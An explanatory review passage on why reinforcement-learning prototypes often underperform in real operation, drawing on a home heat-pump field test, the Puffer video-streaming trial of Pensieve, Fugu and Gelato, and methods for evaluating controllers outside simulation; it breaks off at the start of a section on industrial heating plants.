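# Why Research AI Systems Fail in Real Operations, and What Field Studies Show

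## What a research prototype assumes and how field tests check it

Researchers build a research prototype to show that a method works. They test it in simulation or on stored data and compare it with a baseline, the existing method, which is often a simple hand-written rule. Deployment means using a system in real operation, where its output affects people or equipment. Many AI systems that beat the baseline as prototypes do worse in deployment, or their intended users abandon them. Documented examples come from video streaming, building energy, wildlife protection, hospitals and public health.

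Much of what researchers know about the difference between research prototypes and real operations comes from field studies, which examine a system, or the work it is meant to support, where that work happens. Some failures come from the algorithm, and others from the builders' assumptions about the setting. These assumptions are easiest to see in reinforcement learning (RL), because anyone who uses it has to write most of them down. RL trains a system to choose a sequence of actions that maximises a numerical reward.

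### A thermostat, element by element

For a thermostat that sets the heating once an hour, the state is the indoor and outdoor temperature, sunshine and time of day when the heating is set. The action is the amount of heating. The transition is how the state changes from one hour to the next. For example, a low heating level on a frosty night leads to a colder room. The reward is an hourly number that stands in for what the occupants want. The policy is the rule that maps the state to an action. "Full heat below 19 °C, otherwise off" is one policy, and an RL algorithm looks for a better one by trial and error.

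The algorithm maximises a sum over future hours,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where each $r$ is one hour's reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later hours less weight. Heating at five in the morning costs money at once and pays off at six, when the occupants get up, and only a sum over several hours can register that. The textbook version of the problem, a Markov decision process, adds the condition that the current state and action contain everything useful for predicting the next state.

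*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long test of a controller of this kind in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana, where it adjusted a heat pump's thermostat. The test ran into some trouble with every element above.

Prototypes usually assume that sensors capture every relevant quantity. The controller in Indiana read the air temperature in the return duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere in the house, so the two worked from different temperatures. No instrument measured the heat stored in the building's structure, so the controller used an estimate. RL researchers call a setting partially observable when the system gets only incomplete or noisy signals of the true state.

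Prototypes also commonly assume that the equipment can carry out every action. The controller computed a heating power in kilowatts, but the thermostat accepted only target temperatures, in steps of half a degree. The researchers therefore rounded the temperature that the controller expected for the next hour and sent that to the thermostat. As a result, the heat pump sometimes drew far more or less power than planned.

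The transition has to come from somewhere too, either a simulator or a model learned from data. The Indiana controller learned the values in a small physical model:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1}{C}\left(Q + A\,I + \frac{F - T}{R_F} + \frac{O - T}{R_O}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the indoor temperature and $C$ is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. The two fractions in the brackets are the heat arriving from the building's fabric, at temperature $F$, and from outdoors, at temperature $O$, each slowed by a resistance $R$. $Q$ is the heat from the heating system. $I$ is the strength of the sunshine, which $A$ converts into heat, so $A$ should be positive. During the month the learned value of $A$ drifted below zero, which meant that sunshine cooled the house in the controller's model. The training data contained mostly constant temperature settings, so it held little information about how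 the house responds to change, and the controller did not experiment to gather more. The controller still saved energy, so a model that gets the physics wrong does not always ruin the result.

The reward caused subtler problems. It subtracted \$0.15 for each kilowatt-hour and \$3 for each hour spent one degree away from the target, plus a charge for peak demand. Without the peak charge, an hour with 3 kWh of heating and a room one degree too cold scores −(0.45 + 3.00) = −3.45. Prototype builders tend to treat such a number as a measure of what the operator wants. After correction for outdoor temperature, the RL controller used 20.9% less energy than ordinary operation at a constant setting. But the house averaged 18.3 °C under RL and 19.9 °C under ordinary operation. When Mulayim and colleagues compared days by the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes the savings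 from keeping the house cooler, the RL controller used only 8.0% less energy.

The occupants also reported discomfort three times. Two of those reports came when the indoor temperature was 18 °C, exactly what they had said they preferred for those hours, so the discomfort term in the reward was zero even though they felt uncomfortable. Their stated preference was a proxy measure, an easily measured substitute for the outcome that matters.

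Bad policies early in training are usually acceptable in a prototype. The Indiana controller started by imitating records of the existing thermostat, then adjusted as data came in. It kept the house quite cold at first, and the remaining discomfort report came on the second day.

A month is long for this field. All the earlier peer-reviewed field experiments with RL in homes that Mulayim and colleagues could find add up to 43 days.

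### What a simulator permits

Most RL prototypes learn in a simulator and never run in a real house. *Position* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software in which interactions have no consequences. Researchers can therefore run many copies at once, reset the simulator to any state they like, and sample several outcomes of the same action. PQN, one of the algorithms the paper discusses, learns from as many as 1,024 copies of its environment, whereas a building operator has only one building.

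Researchers using a simulator can also reasonably save the best policy found at any point in training and report its score. In deployment, every hour of learning counts, including the bad ones. Vandergrift and colleagues show a learning curve that rises and then deteriorates. That result is decent for someone who needs only the saved policy, but bad for someone whose equipment is controlled by the algorithm as it keeps learning.

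The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and on the real system. The gap can vary between methods, so the one that scores best in simulation may not be the best on the real system. In the robot experiments of *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), several methods with strong simulated results failed to transfer reliably to hardware. Policies trained with the paper's own method often did better on the real robot than in simulation, where the researchers had deliberately varied the conditions widely.

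### Nine challenges from 2019, and what has changed

Three researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind tried to explain why RL had spread so slowly beyond games and simulators. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, named nine challenges:

1. Learning from fixed logs. Often the only data are records of what a previous controller or a human operator did.
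2. Learning on the real system from few samples. Exploration costs money or does damage, and one step can take an hour or several months.
3. Large, continuous sets of states and actions. A cooling plant has many sensors and actuators, and a recommender system chooses from a huge catalogue.
4. Safety constraints. A constraint is a limit the system must respect whatever its reward, such as a maximum temperature. Violations are rare in the logs, so the logs teach little about them.
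5. Partial observability and change. Nobody measures the build-up in a pipe, and a pump loses efficiency with age.
6. Unclear or conflicting rewards. Operators want several things at once, and may care more about the worst case than the average.
7. Explanation. The people who run a system want to understand a policy and its actions.
8. Speed. The system has to compute each action as fast as the equipment needs it.
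9. Delay. Sensors, actuators and rewards can all lag, sometimes by an unknown amount.

The list describes the situation in 2019. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built every challenge on the list except explanation into simulated control tasks, then trained two of the leading algorithms of the time on them. When they combined several challenges in mild form, both algorithms failed quickly.

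Some of the listed challenges have since become less serious. In robotics, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, carried out more than 100 training runs on three kinds of physical robot and identified ordinary design choices that make learning on the hardware stable. Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a RAND study of possible uses in the US Department of Defense, found many published solutions to individual challenges but none that addressed all the challenges likely in a broad military application. Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, argue that the usual benchmarks remain idealised, fully observable and stationary. Their replacement tasks, which include a dam and a lift, are more realistic but are still simulations.

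*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one of two 2026 surveys that update the 2019 list, focuses on systems that interact with people, such as phone apps that decide when to send a health prompt. It describes two main obstacles. The first is the scarcity of interaction, which is close to the 2019 point about few samples, except that users can also leave, and a person who gets too many badly timed prompts deletes the app. The second goes beyond the 2019 list. Technology and health care change so much within a few years that a team has to redesign the state, action and reward, and so must plan for a series of deployments.

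*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) found few field applications of reinforcement learning (RL) outside games, robotics and language models, and even fewer that were adequately documented. Many papers labeled "real-world" report only simulator runs or tests on historical data. Almost all the confirmed cases come from a few very large technology firms, where RL controls one narrow component of a system that already worked. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, for example, RL estimates the value of having a driver in a given place, and a conventional algorithm matches drivers to riders. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes a similar shortage of real tests for connected devices in buildings, traffic and railways.

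According to Rawat, live deployments typically improve on the existing system by one or two percent, while simulations and tests on historical data report gains of tens of percent and sometimes more than a hundred. These figures come from different systems, so the gap between them does not measure how much a given policy loses when deployed. Part of the gap probably reflects how well engineers had already tuned the existing systems. Some live gains are larger, such as the 11.8% increase in revenue per available room in a pilot at five hotels of a Chinese budget chain.

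Rawat lists no confirmed deployment in health care, whereas Gazi and colleagues cite several recent clinical trials of RL for health support. Both can be right because a trial is not yet routine operation, but the count depends heavily on how deployment is defined.

### Ways of testing outside the laboratory

Testing on stored data takes the fewest resources. Researchers can test a prediction model by comparing its output with recorded outcomes. A new policy is harder to test this way because the records show only what followed from the old policy's actions. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate how well the new policy would do, commonly by giving more weight to the ones in which the old policy acted as the new one would.

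Rawat demonstrates the weakness of such estimates with a simulated shop whose customers come to expect discounts. Of the six pricing policies compared, the best charges full price. The stored data come from a period of random discounts, which had raised customers' expectations. The full-price policy would spend three quarters of its time in a market where expectations are lower than in 99% of the data. The data therefore include every action but rarely the situations this policy would usually face. One standard estimator ranked the six policies no better than chance, with a correlation of −0.04 between estimated and true order. With the same amount of data from seven varied past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70.

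Shadow mode means running a system on live data while hiding its output from the people doing the work. It exposes missing or late inputs and slow computation. It also measures a prediction model's accuracy on current cases, not only past ones. But nobody acts on the output, so shadow mode cannot show what would happen if they did.

A before-and-after comparison runs the system in real operation and compares the results with an earlier period, so the measured effect includes anything else that changed in between. Mulayim and colleagues compared 23 days of RL in early 2025 with 65 baseline days from the winter of 2022–23, using regression to correct for the weather. The 95% confidence interval around their 20.9% saving still ran from 2.6% to 38.3%, and a weather correction cannot account for changes in how the occupants lived. A comparison group can help separate the system's effect from other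 changes. Tmall, Alibaba's shopping site, could not legally show different customers different prices at the same time, so, as Rawat recounts, its researchers compared how results changed for products priced by RL and for similar products priced manually.

Alternating between two methods each day lets engineers compare them closer together in time. Engineers testing BCOOLER, an RL controller for the cooling plants of large buildings, switched daily between it and the existing controller, then compared periods with similar outdoor temperature and load. They excluded the two hours after each switch because the previous controller's effects carried over. If one controller over-cooled a room, the next would need less energy and appear more efficient than it was. DiDi alternated its dispatch methods every three hours for the same kind of comparison.

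In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or sites get the new system, so with enough of them, the groups differ in other ways only by luck. Internet companies constantly run such trials, which they call A/B tests. Detecting small effects requires very large trials. Meta tested a system for advertising bids, tuned with reinforcement learning, in two trials of one week each. Each trial covered about 50 billion ad impressions, and the measured gains were 0.17% and 0.16%.

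This ordering concerns only outcomes and assumes that the test covers the right thing. A test on part of a system can mislead in any of these designs. Alibaba tried an RL bidding policy on ten advertisers who did not compete for the same keywords, and purchases per unit of cost rose by 35%. When the same policy was used among a thousand competing advertisers, the gain was 6%. Rawat attributes the smaller gain to competition that the policy ignored.

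Testing a new heating controller in only part of a building can exaggerate its savings. If the controller heats one room less, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heaters use extra energy that the test room's meter doesn't record. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) and *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates When Controlling Only Part* (2026) both address this error (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning), which undermines much of the older evidence. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) found only two earlier field studies of home heating and cooling control that had run for more than two weeks, measured the baseline instead of simulating it, and either covered the whole building or accounted for the adjacent rooms.

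### What observation and interviews can show

Every test above compares outcomes that somebody chose to record. If a hospital runs a randomised trial of an alert and finds no effect, the alert may have been wrong, or it may have been right but appeared on a screen that nobody looks at during a night shift. The trial result is the same in both cases, but someone observing the ward for an evening can tell which happened.

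Observing people at work and interviewing them also helps identify requirements, which describe what a system must do, and under what conditions, to be useful in its setting. Some requirements appear in no data set. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the people responsible for a system often take its safety constraints for granted and never specify them. An algorithm cannot learn a limit if the reward omits it and the logs contain no cases of anyone crossing it.

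Such a requirement shaped the design at the Chinese hotel chain. Managers would not act on a room allocation they could not explain, so the designers had the RL component recommend the average discount, a single number that managers already used in their own reasoning. More accurate demand forecasts would not have resolved the managers' objection.

Observation cannot measure the size of an effect. A few weeks at two or three sites may explain why staff ignore a system, but not how many sites have the same problem or whether patients are worse off as a result. Without both observation and a study that measures effects, a team has to guess at either the cause of a problem or its size.

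### Which cases reach print

Published cases are a selected sample. A company that switches off a pilot has little reason to write a paper about it, and a research group whose prototype never got past a partner's IT department usually has no data to publish. Nobody knows how many such failures there are, so the success rate of deployments can't be calculated from published cases.

Published accounts are also selective, because operators mostly report on their own systems and choose what to disclose. The account of DeepStock, an RL system that reorders stock for more than 100,000 products on Tmall, omits implementation details for confidentiality, and Rawat describes its first pilot as running on a "cherry-picked" tenth of the international products. Firms presumably keep some successes secret too, when they see a commercial advantage in doing so. Detailed accounts of failure are the rarest.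 They tend to come from outsiders who had access to the data or from developers who chose to study their own disappointing results, and both are too uncommon for these cases to be typical.

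## Video streaming: a controller trained in simulation and tested on real viewers

Learned controllers are unusually easy to test on online video. The software makes the same small decision every few seconds, the result appears almost at once, and a bad choice only blurs or freezes the picture. Researchers at MIT published Pensieve, an RL controller for this decision, in 2017. Two years later, a Stanford group compared it with simpler methods in a randomised trial with tens of thousands of viewers.

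### How a player chooses picture quality

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of two to six seconds and stores every chunk in several versions. A version with a higher bitrate, meaning more data per second of video, usually looks better but takes longer to download. Downloaded chunks wait in a buffer, which drains at a steady rate as the video plays. If the buffer empties, the picture freezes until the next chunk arrives, which is called a stall. An adaptive bitrate algorithm, or controller, picks which version of each chunk to download.

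If the buffer holds $b$ seconds of video, the chosen version has size $s$, the connection delivers data at rate $c$ and each chunk lasts $T$ seconds, then after the download the buffer holds

$$b' = \max\left(0,\; b - \frac{s}{c}\right) + T$$

Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds of video, each chunk lasts 2 seconds and the connection carries 4 megabits per second. A high-quality chunk of 10 megabits takes 2.5 seconds to download, and the buffer then holds 2.5 seconds, including the new chunk. If the connection drops to 2 megabits per second just as the download starts, the same chunk takes 5 seconds and the video freezes for 2 seconds. A 2-megabit version would have arrived in 1 second. The controller has to choose a version before the connection speed during the download is known, and choosing a larger one leaves less buffer for later chunks.

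Researchers usually score a controller by quality of experience (QoE), which adds up picture quality and subtracts penalties for stalls and abrupt changes in quality. The weights vary between studies.

Buffer-based control is the simple baseline. It sets a limit on chunk size that is small when the buffer is nearly empty and rises as the buffer fills. It does not forecast network conditions.

Model-predictive control (MPC) forecasts download speed. The version relevant here averages the speeds of the last five downloads, calculates how the buffer would change under different choices for the next few chunks, and picks the plan with the best QoE. It fetches only the first chunk of that plan, then repeats the process. A cautious variant, RobustMPC, lowers the speed forecast according to its largest recent error.

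### Pensieve and its simulator

*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) argues that fixed rules need retuning for each kind of network and that MPC depends on a speed forecast that is often wrong. Pensieve replaces the rule with a neural network that chooses which version of the next chunk to fetch. Its inputs include recent download speeds, the buffer level and the sizes of the available versions, and it is trained with QoE as the reward.

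Training on real players would have been slow because each chunk takes seconds to download. Mao and colleagues therefore wrote a simulator that computes each download time from the chunk's size and a trace, which is a recording of a real connection's speed over time. In the simulator, Pensieve could go through 100 hours of video in 10 minutes.

An example in the Pensieve paper shows why RL looked promising. The reward in this example strongly favoured high-definition video. Pensieve fetched chunks at the lowest quality until it had a large buffer, then jumped to high definition and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. RobustMPC planned only five chunks ahead, too few for the later gain in quality to outweigh a low-quality start, so it chose qualities in between.

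In tests with replayed traces and on some real networks, Pensieve's average QoE was 12% to 25% higher than that of the best existing method.

### The Puffer trial

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested this claim in *Learning in situ* on Puffer, a free website they built at Stanford to stream six broadcast television channels live. They found viewers through Google and Reddit advertisements, press coverage and payments to online workers. Big events such as the Super Bowl brought in many more viewers.

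Puffer randomly assigned a controller to each visit, and viewers did not know which one they had. All the controllers ran on the same server with the same player, so no controller could benefit from differences in the rest of the software. To give Pensieve a fair chance, the researchers asked its designers how to set it up for live television, trained six versions on that advice, and kept the one that worked best on a few real networks.

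The main comparison ran for about eight months between January and October 2019. After excluding other experiments and streams that played for less than four seconds, Yan and colleagues had 637,189 streams from 54,612 internet addresses. A new stream starts whenever a viewer changes channel. The streams totaled 13.1 years of video, with at least 2.5 years for each controller.

| Controller | Picture quality (dB) | Time stalled (%) | Mean time on the player (minutes) | Variation in quality (dB) |
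|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based control | 16.56 | 0.19 | 32.1 | 1.11 |
| MPC | 16.61 | 0.22 | 30.8 | 0.79 |
| RobustMPC | 16.01 | 0.12 | 31.0 | 0.98 |
| Pensieve | 16.26 | 0.17 | 31.6 | 1.05 |
| Fugu | 16.64 | 0.13 | 33.6 | 0.74 |

SSIM measures picture quality by how closely the compressed picture resembles the original, and a higher score is better. Fugu is the Stanford group's own controller.

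These figures differ somewhat from those in an earlier preprint with the same title, by Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), which was based on only 8.5 years of video. The biggest change is in how much longer people with Fugu watched than the others, which fell from 10–20% in the preprint to 5–9% in the final paper.

Pensieve's picture quality was clearly worse than buffer-based control's, by 0.30 dB. Its stall rate was slightly lower, 0.17% against 0.19%, but the margin of error on each controller's stall rate was between 13% and 21% of the rate itself, so the trial could not establish which stalled less. Pensieve's quality also fluctuated a little less. Pensieve stalled less than MPC but had a worse picture, and it stalled more than RobustMPC but had a better picture. Only Fugu did better than Pensieve on every measure in the table.

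Pensieve showed no sign in the trial of the general advantage it had in its original tests, although the trial did not show that it was a bad controller. Buffer-based control, which researchers had mostly used as a baseline, performed well against far more complicated methods.

### Why the earlier tests misled

Yan and colleagues built a test like Pensieve's original one to see what had changed. Automated players repeatedly played a ten-minute clip over a simulated connection that replayed more than 15 hours of broadband traces from the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC. In this simulation, Pensieve stalled the least of the five controllers and MPC had the best picture quality, but the ranking was different with real viewers.

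The traces were part of the problem, because FCC connections had a noticeably different spread of speeds from the connections of Puffer's viewers. A trace of download speeds also leaves out much of what happens on the internet, such as changing delays and competition from other traffic. Most of the original evaluation of Pensieve used a single test video, which presents far fewer situations than live television.

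Unrepresentative speeds don't seem to be the whole explanation. At the request of the paper's reviewers, the Stanford group trained a new Pensieve on traces from randomly chosen Puffer sessions and ran it for a month in early 2020. It did better than the original but still significantly worse than buffer-based control and Fugu.

The mismatch between training and use still matters a great deal. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Pensieve on mobile traces from Norway and Belgium and on four kinds of synthetic network, then tested it both on the same kind of network and on the others. It beat buffer-based control when the training and test networks matched, but was typically worse when they differed, sometimes by a lot. As a safety net, they proposed using Pensieve while conditions look familiar and switching to buffer-based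 control when they don't. One way to detect unfamiliar conditions is to train five copies of Pensieve from different random starting points and check whether their outputs still agree.

Stalls also make short tests unreliable, because they are rare and very uneven. Only 4% of the streams in the Puffer trial had any stalls, which totaled 7.9 days in 13.1 years. A test of a few hours may include hardly any bad connections, or a single very bad one may determine the result. Some earlier papers had reported gains of around 10% to 15% from real-world tests lasting hours or days.

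### How much data a comparison needs

Yan and colleagues calculated that even a year of video per controller would not be enough to detect a 20% difference in stalling with 95% confidence.

With at least 2.5 years of video per controller, the margin of error on the share of time stalled was ±13% at best. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a single year would give about

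$$13\% \times \sqrt{2.5} \approx 21\%$$

Now suppose that controller A really stalls for 0.20% of the time and controller B for 0.16%, which is 20% less. After a year, the estimate for A has a margin of about 0.041 percentage points and the estimate for B about 0.033. The two errors are independent, so the margin on the difference between A and B is

$$\sqrt{0.041^2 + 0.033^2} \approx 0.053$$

The true difference of 0.04 points is smaller than the margin, so an experimenter who measured exactly that difference could not rule out that the controllers were equally good or that A was slightly better.

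This makes RL on live viewers hard too. The algorithm learns by changing its actions slightly and measuring whether the reward changes, and random variation between connections easily hides the effect. The Stanford group estimates that it takes about two years of video to reliably tell apart two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. Puffer was collecting about 60 days of video per day, so one such comparison would use all of its traffic for 12 days, and training needs a great many comparisons.

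A simulator avoids this noise because it can run every controller on the same traces. But its precise results are misleading if the traces leave out the conditions that cause trouble, and repeating the runs will not reveal the omission.

Yan and colleagues understood YouTube to have more than 60 million streams running at any moment. At that rate, YouTube would accumulate two years of video in about a second. They noted that statistical noise might therefore be a concern mainly for small and medium-sized academic studies, while large companies would have to worry more about systematic errors.

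### Fugu: learning only the forecast

Fugu uses machine learning more narrowly than Pensieve does. A neural network predicts how long each possible download will take, and a conventional MPC planner uses those predictions to choose the chunks.

This makes training much easier. Soon after the server sends a chunk, it can compare the actual download time with the prediction. Learning from inputs paired with correct answers like these is called supervised learning. It needs records but no simulator, so the Stanford group could train Fugu's predictor directly on data from Puffer's viewers.

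The predictor differs from the usual speed forecast in three ways. It accounts for the size of the proposed chunk, because large and small chunks often download at different speeds on the same connection. It uses the server's low-level measurements of the connection, such as the delay and the amount of data still in transit. It also gives probabilities for 21 ranges of download time instead of one best guess, so the planner can allow for a small chance of a very slow download.

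Fugu and MPC used the same planner and objective, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the predictor. Stalling fell from 0.22% with MPC's simple speed forecast to 0.13% with Fugu's learned predictor, while picture quality stayed about the same. RobustMPC stalled slightly less than Fugu but had the worst picture quality in the trial.

The researchers also tested weakened versions of Fugu on real viewers. Fugu stalled five times as much when it used a single best guess instead of probabilities, and 2.5 times as much when a linear model replaced its neural network. A version with the same design but trained on simulated connections did worse than every other controller in the test, so Fugu's success depended heavily on where its training data came from.

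The age of the training data mattered much less. The group retrained Fugu every day on the previous two weeks of records and compared it with versions left unchanged for up to 11 months. They found no benefit from the daily retraining, to their "surprise and disappointment".

Fugu's viewers also stayed longer, but this is weaker evidence of a better experience than it looks. The difference came entirely from sessions of more than three hours, about 4% of the total, and the researchers could not explain it. They were also unsure whether Fugu would work as well from a different server, since all of Puffer's video came from one university data centre.

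### Did the trial measure the right thing?

Pensieve had learned to maximise bitrate, but the trial judged it on picture quality, measured by SSIM. The two often diverge, because a football match needs much more data than a still studio shot to look good. Unlike Pensieve, the other four controllers received the SSIM of every available version before choosing one. *Comyco* (2019) criticises most controllers of the time, including Pensieve, for ignoring perceived picture quality, which meant they could learn strategies that viewers did not want.

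Yan and colleagues accept that Pensieve might have done better with access to SSIM. But the choice of measure cannot fully explain its results, because Pensieve came second to buffer-based control even on bitrate, which it was built to maximise.

RL did better in a much larger test. Some of Pensieve's designers worked with Facebook on a similar controller for its video service. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared it with Facebook's existing hand-written controller in a week-long randomised test of more than 30 million sessions. The RL controller raised bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. On poor connections, where the choice of version matters more, it raised bitrate by 5.9% and reduced stalls by 2.4%.

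The gain in bitrate is small compared with the 12–25% gain in QoE in the original tests, although the two measure different things. The fall in stalls is less certain because, according to Yan and colleagues, it was within the statistical noise even with 30 million sessions. A fall of a fraction of a percent would still matter at Facebook's scale, because it could save viewers years of combined waiting per day.

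The Facebook team had to change a good deal to get this far. They trained the controller on more than 100,000 traces from the service itself. Because some connections are better than others, they replayed each trace several times and compared the controller's results only with other runs on the same trace, which separated the effect of its decisions from the effect of the connection. They also needed a reward that would improve quality without increasing stalls, and used a search procedure to set its weights.

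The team eventually replaced the neural network with a linear function of connection speed and buffer level. This function closely matched the network's decisions, and engineers could read and check it, but it raised stalling by 0.8% compared with the network.

### Why replaying a trace can give the wrong answer

Even traces from the right viewers can be misleading, because the controller running at the time affected the recorded speeds. Internet connections take a moment to reach full speed, so a small chunk often finishes downloading before then.

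Suppose a connection can carry 8 megabits per second but loses 0.2 seconds at the start of every download. A cautious controller requests a chunk of 0.8 megabits, which takes 0.3 seconds, so the trace records a speed of 2.7 megabits per second. A simulator using this trace predicts that a bolder controller's 4-megabit chunk would take 1.5 seconds to download, but on the real connection it would take 0.7 seconds. The simulator therefore makes the bolder controller look much more likely to stall than it is.

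*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) found this kind of bias in more than ten months of Puffer data. The researchers tried to predict buffer levels for viewers with buffer-based control, using only traces from viewers with a different controller, BOLA2. An ordinary simulator produced a distribution that looked more like BOLA2's than like that of buffer-based control. A neural network trained to imitate the streaming system did the same, which suggests that a more flexible simulator does not solve the problem by itself.

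Their own simulator, CausalSim, treats the recorded speed as the joint result of the controller's choice and a hidden state of the connection:

$$m_t = F(a_t, u_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the recorded speed for chunk $t$, $a_t$ is the controller's choice and $u_t$ is the hidden state, such as the true capacity of the line. An ordinary simulator leaves out $a_t$ and uses the same $m_t$ whatever the controller chooses.

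Puffer assigned viewers to controllers at random, so the hidden states should have the same distribution in every group. CausalSim estimates the hidden states by looking for values that satisfy this condition. To simulate a new controller, it keeps the estimated hidden state and recalculates the speed for that controller's choice.

Alomar and colleagues then tested CausalSim by using it to find better settings for BOLA1, a hand-written controller that also works from the buffer level. BOLA1 had been stalling more than buffer-based control on Puffer. Anyone relying on the ordinary simulator would have rejected the retuned version, because the simulator predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as much as buffer-based control. On real viewers, the retuned version stalled 0.7 times as much as buffer-based control, with similar picture quality.

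This is only one deployment, and CausalSim made errors of up to 28% when predicting how much video would stall under different controllers. The two alternatives that Alomar and colleagues compared it with had errors of 49–68% and 29–187%. CausalSim also needs data from a randomised trial, which many operators don't have.

### An RL controller that won on Puffer

RL can succeed despite biased traces. In *PLUME*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an RL controller called Gelato in a simulator that replayed Puffer traces in the ordinary way. Gelato then ran on Puffer itself from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison that covered 58.9 years of video.

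Gelato's picture quality was 0.15 dB better than buffer-based control's, and it stalled 81% less. Compared with a version of Fugu that was no longer being retrained, it was 0.12 dB better and stalled 78% less. Compared with the BOLA controller retuned with CausalSim, it was 0.28 dB better and stalled 75% less. According to Patel and colleagues, no earlier controller on Puffer had achieved statistically significant improvements in both quality and stalling. However, Fugu's picture quality varied less than Gelato's (0.53 dB compared with 0.77 dB).

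Plume is the method used to choose the training traces. Most Puffer viewers have fast connections, on which almost any controller does well. In the data from spring 2021, fewer than 6.5% of the traces had an average speed below the bitrate of the best-quality video. A controller trained on randomly chosen traces therefore rarely trains on the connections that cause most of the stalls. Plume sorts the traces into groups with similar characteristics and samples each group equally often. If slow connections made up 5% of the traces and formed one of two groups, they would make up half of the training.

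Patel and colleagues also ran a version of Gelato trained on randomly chosen traces. It stalled 45% less than the retuned BOLA, while the version trained with Plume stalled 75% less. Plume therefore removed a bit more than half of the stalls that remained with random traces, but made almost no difference to average picture quality.

The randomly trained version of Gelato beat buffer-based control, while the Pensieve that the Stanford group retrained on Puffer traces in 2020, also with ordinary sampling, lost to it. Unlike Pensieve, Gelato uses SSIM in its reward, receives the size and SSIM of every version of the next five chunks, and keeps a longer record of recent stalls. These changes probably explain much of the improvement, and they support the complaint that the first trial judged Pensieve on something it was never trained for. But nobody tested the changes one at a time on live viewers,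 so it isn't clear which of them mattered.

A later version of the paper, *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives the number of viewers as more than 280,000. It won the best paper award at the networking conference CoNEXT, according to UC Irvine's *A New Framework for Improved Video Streaming* (2025).

### Learned streaming control in 2026

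Gelato showed that an RL controller trained in a simulator can beat a simple rule on real viewers, but it was tested on the same service that had supplied its training traces. *SABR* (2025) reports that most learned controllers train on a limited set of traces and generalise poorly to unfamiliar networks. It proposes training a controller to imitate a good one first, then using RL.

In *ReForge*, He and Liu (2026) measured the problem in simulation, using nine sets of real network traces. They trained Pensieve and two newer learned controllers on five of the sets, including two from Puffer, and kept the other four for testing on new networks. The table gives the average bitrate-based QoE for some of the controllers, where higher is better.

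| Controller | Five training sets | New 4G | New 5G | New Wi-Fi | New 3G (Norway) | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based control | 1.117 | 2.263 | 3.674 | 1.333 | −0.418 | 1.382 |
| RobustMPC | 1.368 | 2.766 | 3.808 | 2.156 | −0.592 | 1.664 |
| Pensieve | 1.584 | 2.291 | 1.179 | 1.767 | −0.465 | 1.410 |
| ReForge | 1.581 | 2.701 | 3.829 | 2.117 | −0.405 | 1.794 |

Pensieve scored well above both older methods on the kinds of network it had trained on, but RobustMPC beat it on three of the four new kinds. On 5G, Pensieve scored less than a third as much as either older method. The two newer learned controllers had the same problem on 5G, and an operator could not have foreseen it from their scores on the training networks.

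ReForge, He and Liu's own system, keeps five existing controllers, three learned and two hand-written, instead of training a single controller for all networks. A short list of rules determines which controller picks the next chunk. When a new kind of network appears, a large language model uses each controller's results on it to rewrite the rules. The new rules take effect only if they raise the average score in simulation without noticeably lowering the score on any earlier network. The language model is not used during streaming, and people can read every rule.

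This raised the average over all nine sets from 1.43 to 1.79, close to the 1.86 that an operator would get by picking the best of the five controllers for each set. ReForge also still beat the best single controller when He and Liu connected it to a real video player. The test that approves each new set of rules still replays recorded speeds in a copy of Pensieve's simulator, so it can make the same kind of error that Alomar and colleagues found on Puffer.

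## Heating and cooling plants: two reinforcement-learning controllers on real equipment

The Stanford group could run five streaming controllers at once on thousands of viewers. A factory or an office block usually has only one heating or cooling plant, so engineers have to test controllers one after another, under different weather and demand. Mistakes are also more serious, because a bad setting can leave a building cold or wear out a machine. Most researchers therefore stay in simulation. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, counted 654 papers on RL for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, of which only 16 reported a field test.

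Two trials on large plants had opposite results. In Darmstadt, researchers trained a reinforcement-learning controller in a simulator they had matched to the plant, but it did worse than the existing control rules on the real equipment. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane had no simulator, and their controller learned from the plants' own records and saved energy.

### The heating network at the ETA Research Factory

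The ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt is a test site for industrial energy systems. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses an RL controller for the factory's high-temperature heating network. The weather hardly affects this network, which makes experiments on it easier to repeat.

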